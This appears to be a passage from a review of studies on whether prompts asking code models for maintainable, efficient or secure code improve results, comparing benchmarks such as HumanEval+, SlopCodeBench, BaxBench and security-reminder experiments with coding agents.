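All four differences are close to zero, even though the request used four calls and the plain prompt used one. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the request could still modestly raise or lower correctness. None of the scores is near the maximum, so this is a better test than HumanEval+ for the two models that already solved 96% of the HumanEval+ tasks.

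The results were just as mixed on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in real code repositories that became public in July 2026. With the request and four attempts, seven of thirteen models did better than with one attempt without it, and six did worse. Kimi K3 gained the most, going from 65.5% to 70.8%. But it also reached 70.7% with four attempts and no request, so the gain came from the extra attempts.

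Using new problems changed the results more for other techniques. When Kadam asked Gemma 4 31B to plan the structure of a program before writing it, its HumanEval+ score fell from 96.1% to 88.0% with a single call. The score fell further with four calls, but the same technique did slightly better than the plain prompt on the new contests. The model may have memorised solutions to HumanEval+, and the planning step may have disrupted its recall of them. A score of 96% may also have little room to move except down. The data can't separate these explanations, but either way, a loss on HumanEval+ alone is poor evidence that a prompt makes a strong model worse at programming. Jadhav and colleagues' experiment with the senior developer persona used only that benchmark.

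### Asking for fast code

The efficiency scores in the first results table come from EvalPerf, which counts the instructions a processor executes. Counting instructions is more reliable than timing a program. The review cites a study in which running times varied by about 12% between repeated runs, while instruction counts varied by 0.03%. When a single call included the quality request, EvalPerf scores fell for all four models, and the drops for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B were larger than the margin of error.

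A slow program often needs a different algorithm, and an instruction to write efficient code doesn't supply one. If the model already uses the best algorithm it can produce, it may add a cache or a special case that adds more work than it saves. The EvalPerf results are consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require comparing the programs.

A more detailed prompt did better in a separate part of the study, where Kadam compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. The prompt came from MPCO, a technique in which another model writes optimisation instructions tailored to the project, the task and the model that will write the code. With one call per task, MPCO raised the EvalPerf score from 79.4 to 85.0, well beyond the margin of error. The share of correct solutions fell from 93.8% to 81.5% on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but rose from 69.9% to 77.5% on LiveCodeBench. Because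 MPCO was one of 66 techniques tested, its gain needs to be replicated on other models.

Asking for energy-efficient code has had similar results. The review describes an experiment with six models on three kinds of hardware in which such prompts did not consistently save energy. In another experiment, with ten models, the largest saving was 25%, in Python, but only some models and languages benefited, and the experiment counted only correct programs.

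The choice of model also mattered little for efficiency. Across the thirteen models, those that solved more of the new contest problems had far fewer maintainability issues (correlation −0.96), but their code was hardly more efficient (0.22). A team that needs fast code would have to measure its speed, whichever model or wording it uses.

### Opus 5.5 as subject and judge

Claude Opus 5.5 had five roles in the study. It screened the papers for the review, extracted their data, judged the maintainability of the generated code, wrote some of that code, and reviewed its own programs in two of the other techniques. A judge may give higher ratings to code in its own style. This matters most when comparing Opus with other models, and much less when comparing two prompts on the same model, because the same bias applies to both. It could still matter if the request brought out features that Opus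 rates highly. The other judge, from a different company, is a useful check on this bias, and its scores did not support the small gains that Opus reported.

The human ratings were not fully independent. Kadam was one of the raters, and the other four were engineers at the same company. They didn't know which technique had produced a program, but they could sometimes have guessed from its style. The two main raters agreed only moderately (κ = 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

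Kadam computed the maintainability measures for every program, whether or not it worked. A technique that produced more short, broken programs could therefore appear to make code cleaner. This bias is unlikely to have affected the single-call result for the quality request, because that request made programs longer and barely changed their pass rate on HumanEval+.

A bigger limitation is that the study reports one result for the quality request and doesn't show how much that result depends on the wording. Wording mattered a great deal for one of the models that Lin and colleagues tested. The results also come mostly from short Python functions, which require less design than a whole project.

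### Why earlier requests produced cleaner code

Khojah and colleagues found fewer code smells with a persona that specified maintainable code, and Dong found fewer with a request for clean code. Kadam found more issues, and several differences between the studies could explain why.

The starting prompt is probably one of the most important differences between the two experiments. Khojah and colleagues' plain prompt contained only a description of the function, so the persona was the first mention of quality. Kadam's plain prompt already named a specific requirement, so a general request may have added little.

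The studies also counted different things. Khojah and colleagues relied on a small set of Pylint messages, while SonarQube adds many rules of its own. Kadam's results for planning before coding on Gemma 4 31B differed between the two analyzers. On the maintainability tasks, planning slightly raised the number of SonarQube issues, within the margin of error. In the comparison of published techniques, it raised the Pylint score from 6.83 to 7.87 out of 10. The choice of analyzer may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed, and planning took about two calls per task in the second case.

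Khojah and colleagues analysed only functions that passed their tests, while Kadam analysed everything. This difference can't be the main explanation, because Dong also included programs that didn't work and still found fewer smells.

Newer models may also have less to gain, though the review describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4, a fairly recent model, wrote more readable code when given any of four requirements based on an international standard for software quality. With one of them, the density of readability problems fell from 0.88 to 0.69. The baseline came from an earlier batch of programs, which weakens the comparison, but the result suggests that newer models can still respond to a well-specified request.

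The remaining difference is the wording. Both earlier requests mentioned code smells, which gives a model more information than naming a quality does. Testing all three wordings on one model, using both analyzers, with and without the benchmark's own requirement, would show which of these differences matter.

### Requirements that a program can check

The RACE benchmark from *Beyond Correctness* adds a specific requirement to each task, then uses a program to check whether the code is correct and whether it meets the requirement. Most of the readability and maintainability tasks concern naming, length or modularity.

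| Requirement | Source of the tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Code length | HumanEval+ | 492 |
| Naming convention | HumanEval+ | 984 |
| Comments | HumanEval+ | 328 |
| Maintainability index | ClassEval | 100 |
| Modularity | LeetCode | 540 |
| Time and space complexity | LeetCode | 101 |

According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, almost all of the 28 models tested on RACE scored close to zero when they had to meet five requirements at once and also write correct code. That sounds worse than it is. If a model meets each requirement 60% of the time, and success on one doesn't affect the others, it will meet all five only

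0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

of the time, before counting programs that fail their tests. A near-zero score is therefore compatible with a model that follows most individual requests.

The models also often failed to follow requests that went against their usual style. CodeLlama and WizardCoder followed an instruction to use camel case, as in `totalPrice`, less than 30% of the time. Python programmers normally write `total_price`, so the models' training data contained far more of that style. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do much better on such a simple instruction.

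The example also shows that following a requirement is different from writing good code. A model that wrote `totalPrice` would score higher on RACE, but many Python programmers would consider the result less idiomatic. These studies provide little evidence about direct requests for idiomatic code. Kadam counts idiomatic style as part of readability and doesn't test it separately. The naming tasks in RACE come closest to testing it, but naming is only a small part of what experienced programmers mean by idiomatic code.

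*NoFunEval* tested 27 code models on requirements such as efficiency, security and maintainability and found that they generally did poorly. Their accuracy was also low on simple classification questions about code, even when the questions were about whether solutions to HumanEval tasks were correct. A request for good code can help only if the model can tell better code from worse. Chen and colleagues had to assume Codex had this ability when they called it misaligned. Models have improved greatly since January 2024, so the low scores no longer describe what they can do.

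The paper also proposes a prompting method called Coding Concepts, in which the developer gives the model relevant domain knowledge along with the task. This is closer to a concrete requirement than to a general request for quality.

### Code that an agent keeps extending

Testing a single function doesn't show what happens when a program grows. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gives coding agents 36 problems, with 196 checkpoints in all, in which they repeatedly extend their own code to meet new requirements. The problems specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent makes all the design decisions. In the original tests, published in March 2026, no agent solved any problem from start to finish, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints.

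The benchmark measures verbosity (the share of redundant code) and structural erosion (how much complexity builds up in a few parts of the program). According to Kadam's review, erosion increased in 77% of the runs, and the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects.

Asking for better code made the agents' first versions less verbose and less eroded, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate as without the request. There was no such initial improvement in Kadam's experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that the plain prompt here left quality entirely to the agent, so the request had more room to improve it.

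An invented example shows why the rate matters more in a long project. If erosion starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.02 with every extension, a request might lower the starting value to 0.24 but not the rate. After three extensions, the code written with the request would reach 0.30, where the other code started. The request would therefore delay the problem by only three extensions, however long the project continued.

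Newer models do better even without a request for quality. When Kadam ran the benchmark on thirteen models, erosion ranged from 0.33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 0.57 for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. Those runs didn't include such a request, so it isn't known whether one would slow the deterioration of the newest models' code.

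## Asking for secure code, from single functions to coding agents

Kadam's quality request had no consistent effect on security, and experiments focused on security have had mixed results. Asking for secure code did very little in some of them, but in one from October 2026, a single added sentence nearly doubled the number of a coding agent's solutions that both worked and were secure.

### The word "secure" and the security expert

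In *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) tested a plain request for secure code and a persona on 150 Python tasks where security mistakes are easy to make, such as opening a file at a path the user supplies. The plain request added the word "secure" to the prompt, making it "Generate secure Python code". The persona prompt made the same request after telling the model to act as a software security expert, so comparing the two shows what the persona added.

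The researchers took one program per task from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and discarded any that were incomplete or didn't attempt the task. They then used Bandit to count the weaknesses in the rest. The table gives the average number of weaknesses per program.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.756 |
| Request for secure code | 0.487 | 0.476 | 0.662 |
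| Security expert, with the same request | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.666 |
| Request plus protective measures for the expected weakness | 0.379 | 0.582 | 0.600 |
| Request to prevent the top weaknesses in a standard list | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.455 |
| Request, then a security review and a rewrite | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.265 |

The persona didn't improve on the plain request with any model, and on GPT-3.5 it erased the gain from that request. However, none of the differences among the first three rows is statistically significant. On GPT-4, the last two prompts did significantly reduce the number of weaknesses. The effect also varied by type of weakness. The plain request cut GPT-4's uses of weak random numbers from 13 to 4, but Bandit reported 18 to 25 possible command injections under every prompt.

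Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, tried several of these prompts and some of their own on newer models. They generated ten programs for each of 202 Python tasks. They counted a program as vulnerable only if two analyzers, Semgrep and CodeQL, both found the particular weakness that the task invites.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
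|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.97% | 7.65% | 7.43% |
| Request for secure code | 6.93% | 4.16% | Not tested |
| Security expert, without a request | 5.99% | 4.95% | Not tested |
| Security-aware developer who avoids weaknesses | 6.44% | 4.06% | 3.27% |
| Request to avoid all listed types of weakness | 6.63% | 4.60% | 3.61% |
| Request for vulnerable code | 10.10% | 17.43% | 18.76% |

Telling the model it is a security expert, without asking for secure code, is close to a pure expertise claim. On GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 35%, compared with 46% for a plain request for secure code. But unlike "senior developer", "security expert" also signals which quality the user cares about, and that may account for much of the effect.

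The security-aware developer prompt achieved the largest reductions, 47% on GPT-4o-mini and 56% on GPT-4o. Its description of a developer who "avoids weaknesses in the code" is close to a direct request to avoid them, which achieved 51% on GPT-4o. Bruni and colleagues also chose the persona prompt as the best of more than a dozen tried on the same tasks, so chance probably inflated its result slightly. On HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini's pass@1 was 86.8% without the prompt and 86.7% with it, although those tasks offer few opportunities to write insecure code.

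The reduction depends heavily on what the analyzers count. Across all types of weakness, the same sentence lowered the average number of findings per program from 1.27 to 1.11 on GPT-4o-mini and from 1.27 to 1.09 on GPT-4o, reductions of only 13% and 14%. The narrower measure also seems to miss many weaknesses, because when the researchers asked GPT-4o to include the expected weakness, both analyzers found it in fewer than one in five programs.

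None of the additions in the table made GPT-3.5's code more secure, perhaps because the older model was worse than GPT-4o at telling secure code from insecure code. Asking for vulnerable code had less effect on GPT-3.5, multiplying its vulnerability rate by 1.7, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4o.

### An instruction to guard against overflow

In *Broken by Default*, GPT-4o responded much less to a security instruction. The paper tested five models on 50 tasks, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told them to follow good security practice, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code.

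| Model | Vulnerable, ordinary prompt | Vulnerable, security instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |
| Average | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The average drop is ten programs out of 250. If the two sets of programs were independent, that would be about one standard error, so the instruction may have had no effect.

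Authentication and cryptography improved modestly, while memory allocation barely changed. In a typical allocation flaw, a C program multiplies the number of items in a list by the size of each to decide how much memory to reserve, but doesn't check whether the product is too large for the number format. If it is, the product wraps around to a small value and the program reserves too little memory. The instruction named this problem, so it was more specific than a general request for security. The researchers suggest that models omit the check because public C code rarely includes it.

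The detector may also be partly responsible. The researchers' company built it, and its proofs assume 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit computer, multiplying an ordinary 32-bit count by a small item size doesn't overflow. A model writing for such a computer could reasonably leave out the check, and the detector would still report a flaw.

When the researchers asked the models to review 89 of their own programs with formally proven flaws, the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. The test included no safe programs, so it doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag safe ones. But in Tony and colleagues' study, GPT-4 improved greatly after a review and rewrite, which also suggests that a review can get a model to use knowledge that a request at the start does not.

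### One sentence added to 450 tasks

The clearest gains come from an experiment that tested coding agents' code with attacks instead of analyzers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) builds three tasks from each of 150 vulnerabilities in real software. The agent has to fill in the affected functions, rewrite the files that contained them, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The specifications describe what the code must do and never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and replay an attack against the running program.

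Some security tests pass on vulnerable code if it contains text that looks like a fix. To exclude tasks with such tests, the researchers pasted the lines of each real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and dropped the task if its security tests then passed.

Without a security reminder, the best of six agents, running Claude Fable 5, produced working code for 91.1% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 25.1%. The researchers reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for code that met the functional requirements and was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

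| Model | Working, without → with the sentence | Working and secure, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

The first three gains are too large to be luck. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the three tasks built from each vulnerability are related. But even if each set counted as a single task, these gains would still be about three standard errors or more.

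Wu and colleagues didn't test a neutral sentence of the same length, but one would be unlikely to improve security this much while leaving the pass rate almost unchanged. The pass rate may have stayed steady partly because the sentence they tested also reminded the agent to meet the functional requirements.

Sun and colleagues found some support for this result. When their three agents wrote web applications from scratch, a general security hint substantially improved the results for all of them.

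DeepSeek V4-Pro gained only about a point from the reminder. Security experts read 20 of its failed attempts from the runs without the reminder and found gaps in basic defences and validation code that did no real checking. Asking for secure code won't help much if a model can't write the necessary protection.

### Safe parsers and unstated policies

With the reminder, the three agents that benefited wrote working, secure code in about half of the tasks on deserialization (turning stored text back into program objects), file paths and memory safety. Without it, the averages across all six agents were 19%, 24% and 34%. The reminder did little for tasks on information exposure or server-side request forgery (an attacker getting a server to fetch something it shouldn't), where the six agents averaged 0.7% and 2.4% without it.

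The runs without the reminder help explain the difference. One task was to import configuration files written in YAML, a common text format. The Java library's default loader creates any object a file names, so an attacker can upload a file that makes the server run harmful operations. Without a reminder, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader, but Kimi K3 used the default. Its code passed all 33 checks it had written, but none of them used hostile input. Avoiding this flaw only requires treating the file as possibly hostile, which a request for secure code can prompt an agent to do.

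Another task was to define a group of settings, including a password, for a tool that prints its configuration in reports that users often publish. All six agents made the password printable, like the settings around it. Claude Fable 5 checked that the new settings appeared in the output and reported this as correct behavior. The fix changes only two short labels, but the agent has to notice which value is secret and where the output will go.

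The request-forgery example depends even more on a product decision. A server had to load a file from a user-supplied address, and all six agents allowed it to read any file on the disk. The real fix restricts it to one folder. A developer could have prevented the flaw by requiring the server to read only from that folder, whereas the instruction "be secure" doesn't specify which files are off limits.

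These groups are small, with seven vulnerabilities each for deserialization and request forgery and eight for information exposure, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between about half and almost none is large.

### Naming the weakness

A prompt can also tell the agent which weakness to watch for. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SusVibes, a set of 186 features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely in real Python projects. The main runs already included a reminder to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". No run left the reminder out, so the study can't show what effect it had.

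The researchers compared three versions of the prompt using Claude 4 Sonnet in an agent program called SWE-agent.

| Security text | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Reminder, and the agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Reminder, and the prompt names the tested weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the weakness raised the number of solutions that were both working and secure by six, but lowered the number that worked by three. Letting the agent choose the weakness raised the first number by five and lowered the second by 13. Zhao and colleagues see a trade-off between security and working code, but they ran each version only once. Gains of five or six tasks could easily be due to chance. By McNemar's test, the loss of 13 would be significant only if fewer than 44 tasks had changed between working and not working.

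The agent was also poor at choosing the relevant types of weakness. It picked about seven per task, when most tasks had only one, and on average still missed at least a third of the right ones.

Even when a prompt names the right vulnerability, the agent still has a lot to work out. One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a Python web framework. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately if the account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist. An agent warned about timing differences would still have to find the branch that causes one.

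Naming weaknesses has worked better on BaxBench, whose reminder was written to cover the weaknesses its tests check. Claude Opus 4.5 produced working and secure applications 56.1% of the time without the reminder and 68.6% with it, according to published BaxBench results cited in Farinha's *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026). Opus 4.5 is newer than Claude 4 Sonnet, and it was writing new applications rather than adding features to large projects.

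However, more specific prompts don't always work better. Bruni and colleagues found that describing the expected weakness to GPT-4o-mini reduced vulnerable programs by 28%, less than the general sentence about a security-aware developer did.

*PRECEPT* (2026) describes an experiment with six levels of guidance that vary widely in how specific they are. The levels are a one-line reminder, all 218 rules of a secure coding guide, the rules relevant to the weakness, a rule restated for that kind of code, guidance on what the particular task must check, and a description of the actual fix. The hint in SusVibes is near the vague end because it names a category of weakness without specifying what the code must do.

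### A paragraph of requirements for 400 web applications

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested a paragraph of specific security requirements, including safe database queries, passwords hashed with bcrypt or Argon2, protection against forged requests, secure cookies and security headers. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built 100 web applications with the paragraph and 100 without it. Andročec then ran the same scanners on all 400 applications.

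The average number of findings fell from about 20 per application to 13.2 for Claude Code and 13.8 for Codex. Most of the improvement was in basic configuration problems, such as missing headers and cookie options. Serious findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54, though Andročec didn't confirm that any of them could be exploited.

But the paragraph raised the number of outside packages per application from about three to more than six. Scanners reported 344 serious warnings about packages, up from 198, so the total number of serious findings rose. The extra packages explain the increase, because the number of warnings per package didn't rise.

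Three packages, including bcrypt, accounted for all the warnings tied to newly added packages. Twelve applications met the same needs with other packages and had no serious warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Andročec says the paragraph named no packages, but "bcrypt" is the name of both a hashing method and a package, so the wording may have steered agents toward it. A more concrete requirement could name a package without such warnings.

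The agents also built unneeded features. An agent can treat the instruction "hash passwords" as a request to add passwords. In 38 pairs of applications whose specifications included no user accounts, 36 of the applications built with the paragraph had login or session packages, compared with 17 of those built without it.

Andročec checked whether the applications started, and 386 did, but did not check whether they met their specifications. The experiment also had no control paragraph of the same length.

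### Stricter code that fails its tests

Farinha did test whether the code worked. A tool chose security requirements for each task from a general manual, which Farinha had also written. On 59 Python tasks from the DualGauge benchmark, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets rose from 12 to 18, an increase that was not statistically significant.

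GPT-4o judged the DualGauge results. In two tasks, it marked every security test as passed even though the code hadn't run. In two individual verdicts, it cited a requirement number in a code comment as the reason for passing the program. Only programs written with the requirements contained such numbers, which gave them a small unfair advantage.

BaxBench avoids this problem by attacking the applications. Farinha used 28 of its scenarios with Claude Opus 4.5.

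| Security text | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Reminder that names the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |

With the manual's requirements, the number of working but vulnerable applications fell from nine to three, but the number of working and secure ones rose by only one, because fewer applications worked. The last column doesn't show this decline in working applications, so the two kinds of security text look equally good there.

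Six applications failed functional tests that they had passed without the requirements. Two had ordinary bugs. The other four were stricter than the tests expected:

- one refused to start with the benchmark's 11-character secret;
- one required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1";
- one rejected a request that didn't state its content type;
- one rejected a login request with a field that the specification didn't list.

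A security reviewer might prefer some of this behavior, but in a real project it could lock out existing users or break other software. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment with error handling, the model had to choose limits that the prompt didn't specify. A developer who knows the project can state the minimum password length and which fields to accept.

When Claude Opus 4.7 worked as a coding agent on the same 28 scenarios, the manual's requirements didn't raise the number of applications that both worked and were secure either. That number fell from 16 to 15 with one web framework and from 18 to 16 with another. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

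### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies measured different things. A missing security header counts as a finding in Andročec's scans, but it wouldn't affect an attack on an unsafe YAML loader. Attack tests can also miss protections that the code includes. With the manual's requirements, 16 of Farinha's 28 applications limited request rates or resource use, compared with none without the requirements, but no BaxBench test checked for such limits.

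The tasks also leave different amounts of room for improvement. The programs in Kadam's security tasks average about ten lines, and 75% of those Claude Opus 5.5 wrote without the request already worked and were secure. The function tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark average 155 lines, and no agent scored above 25.1% on the whole benchmark without the reminder.

Security text can help agents that work inside existing projects, including those that gained most from Wu and colleagues' sentence. Andročec suggests that it helps mainly when an agent builds an application from nothing, because the agent is still choosing the default settings. SusVibes seems to support this, but it never tested its agents without a reminder. Existing code probably does make the job harder. Without a reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working and secure code for 30.7% of the tasks that rebuilt a larger part of a project,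 but only 20.0% of the tasks that filled in functions, where the surrounding code may have led it back to the original flaw.

Differences between models explain some of the remaining variation. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gained little from sentences that helped other models on the same tasks. Andročec reports a similar split in the original BaxBench results, where a general reminder helped reasoning models but not others.

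GPT-4o produced 56% fewer vulnerable programs with the best sentence in one study, but only 12% fewer with the security instruction in *Broken by Default*. The two studies used different wording and detectors and tested for different weaknesses. The instruction in *Broken by Default* hardly reduced memory flaws, yet these were among the flaws that a reminder reduced most in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Newer models may explain some of that difference, but the memory flaws tested were also different. Integer overflow dominates the memory tasks in *Broken by Default* but accounts for only 4 of the 24 memory vulnerabilities in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Even without a reminder, the agents in their experiment wrote working and secure code in 61% of attempts where the risk was using memory after releasing it, but in only 25% where the risk was integer overflow.
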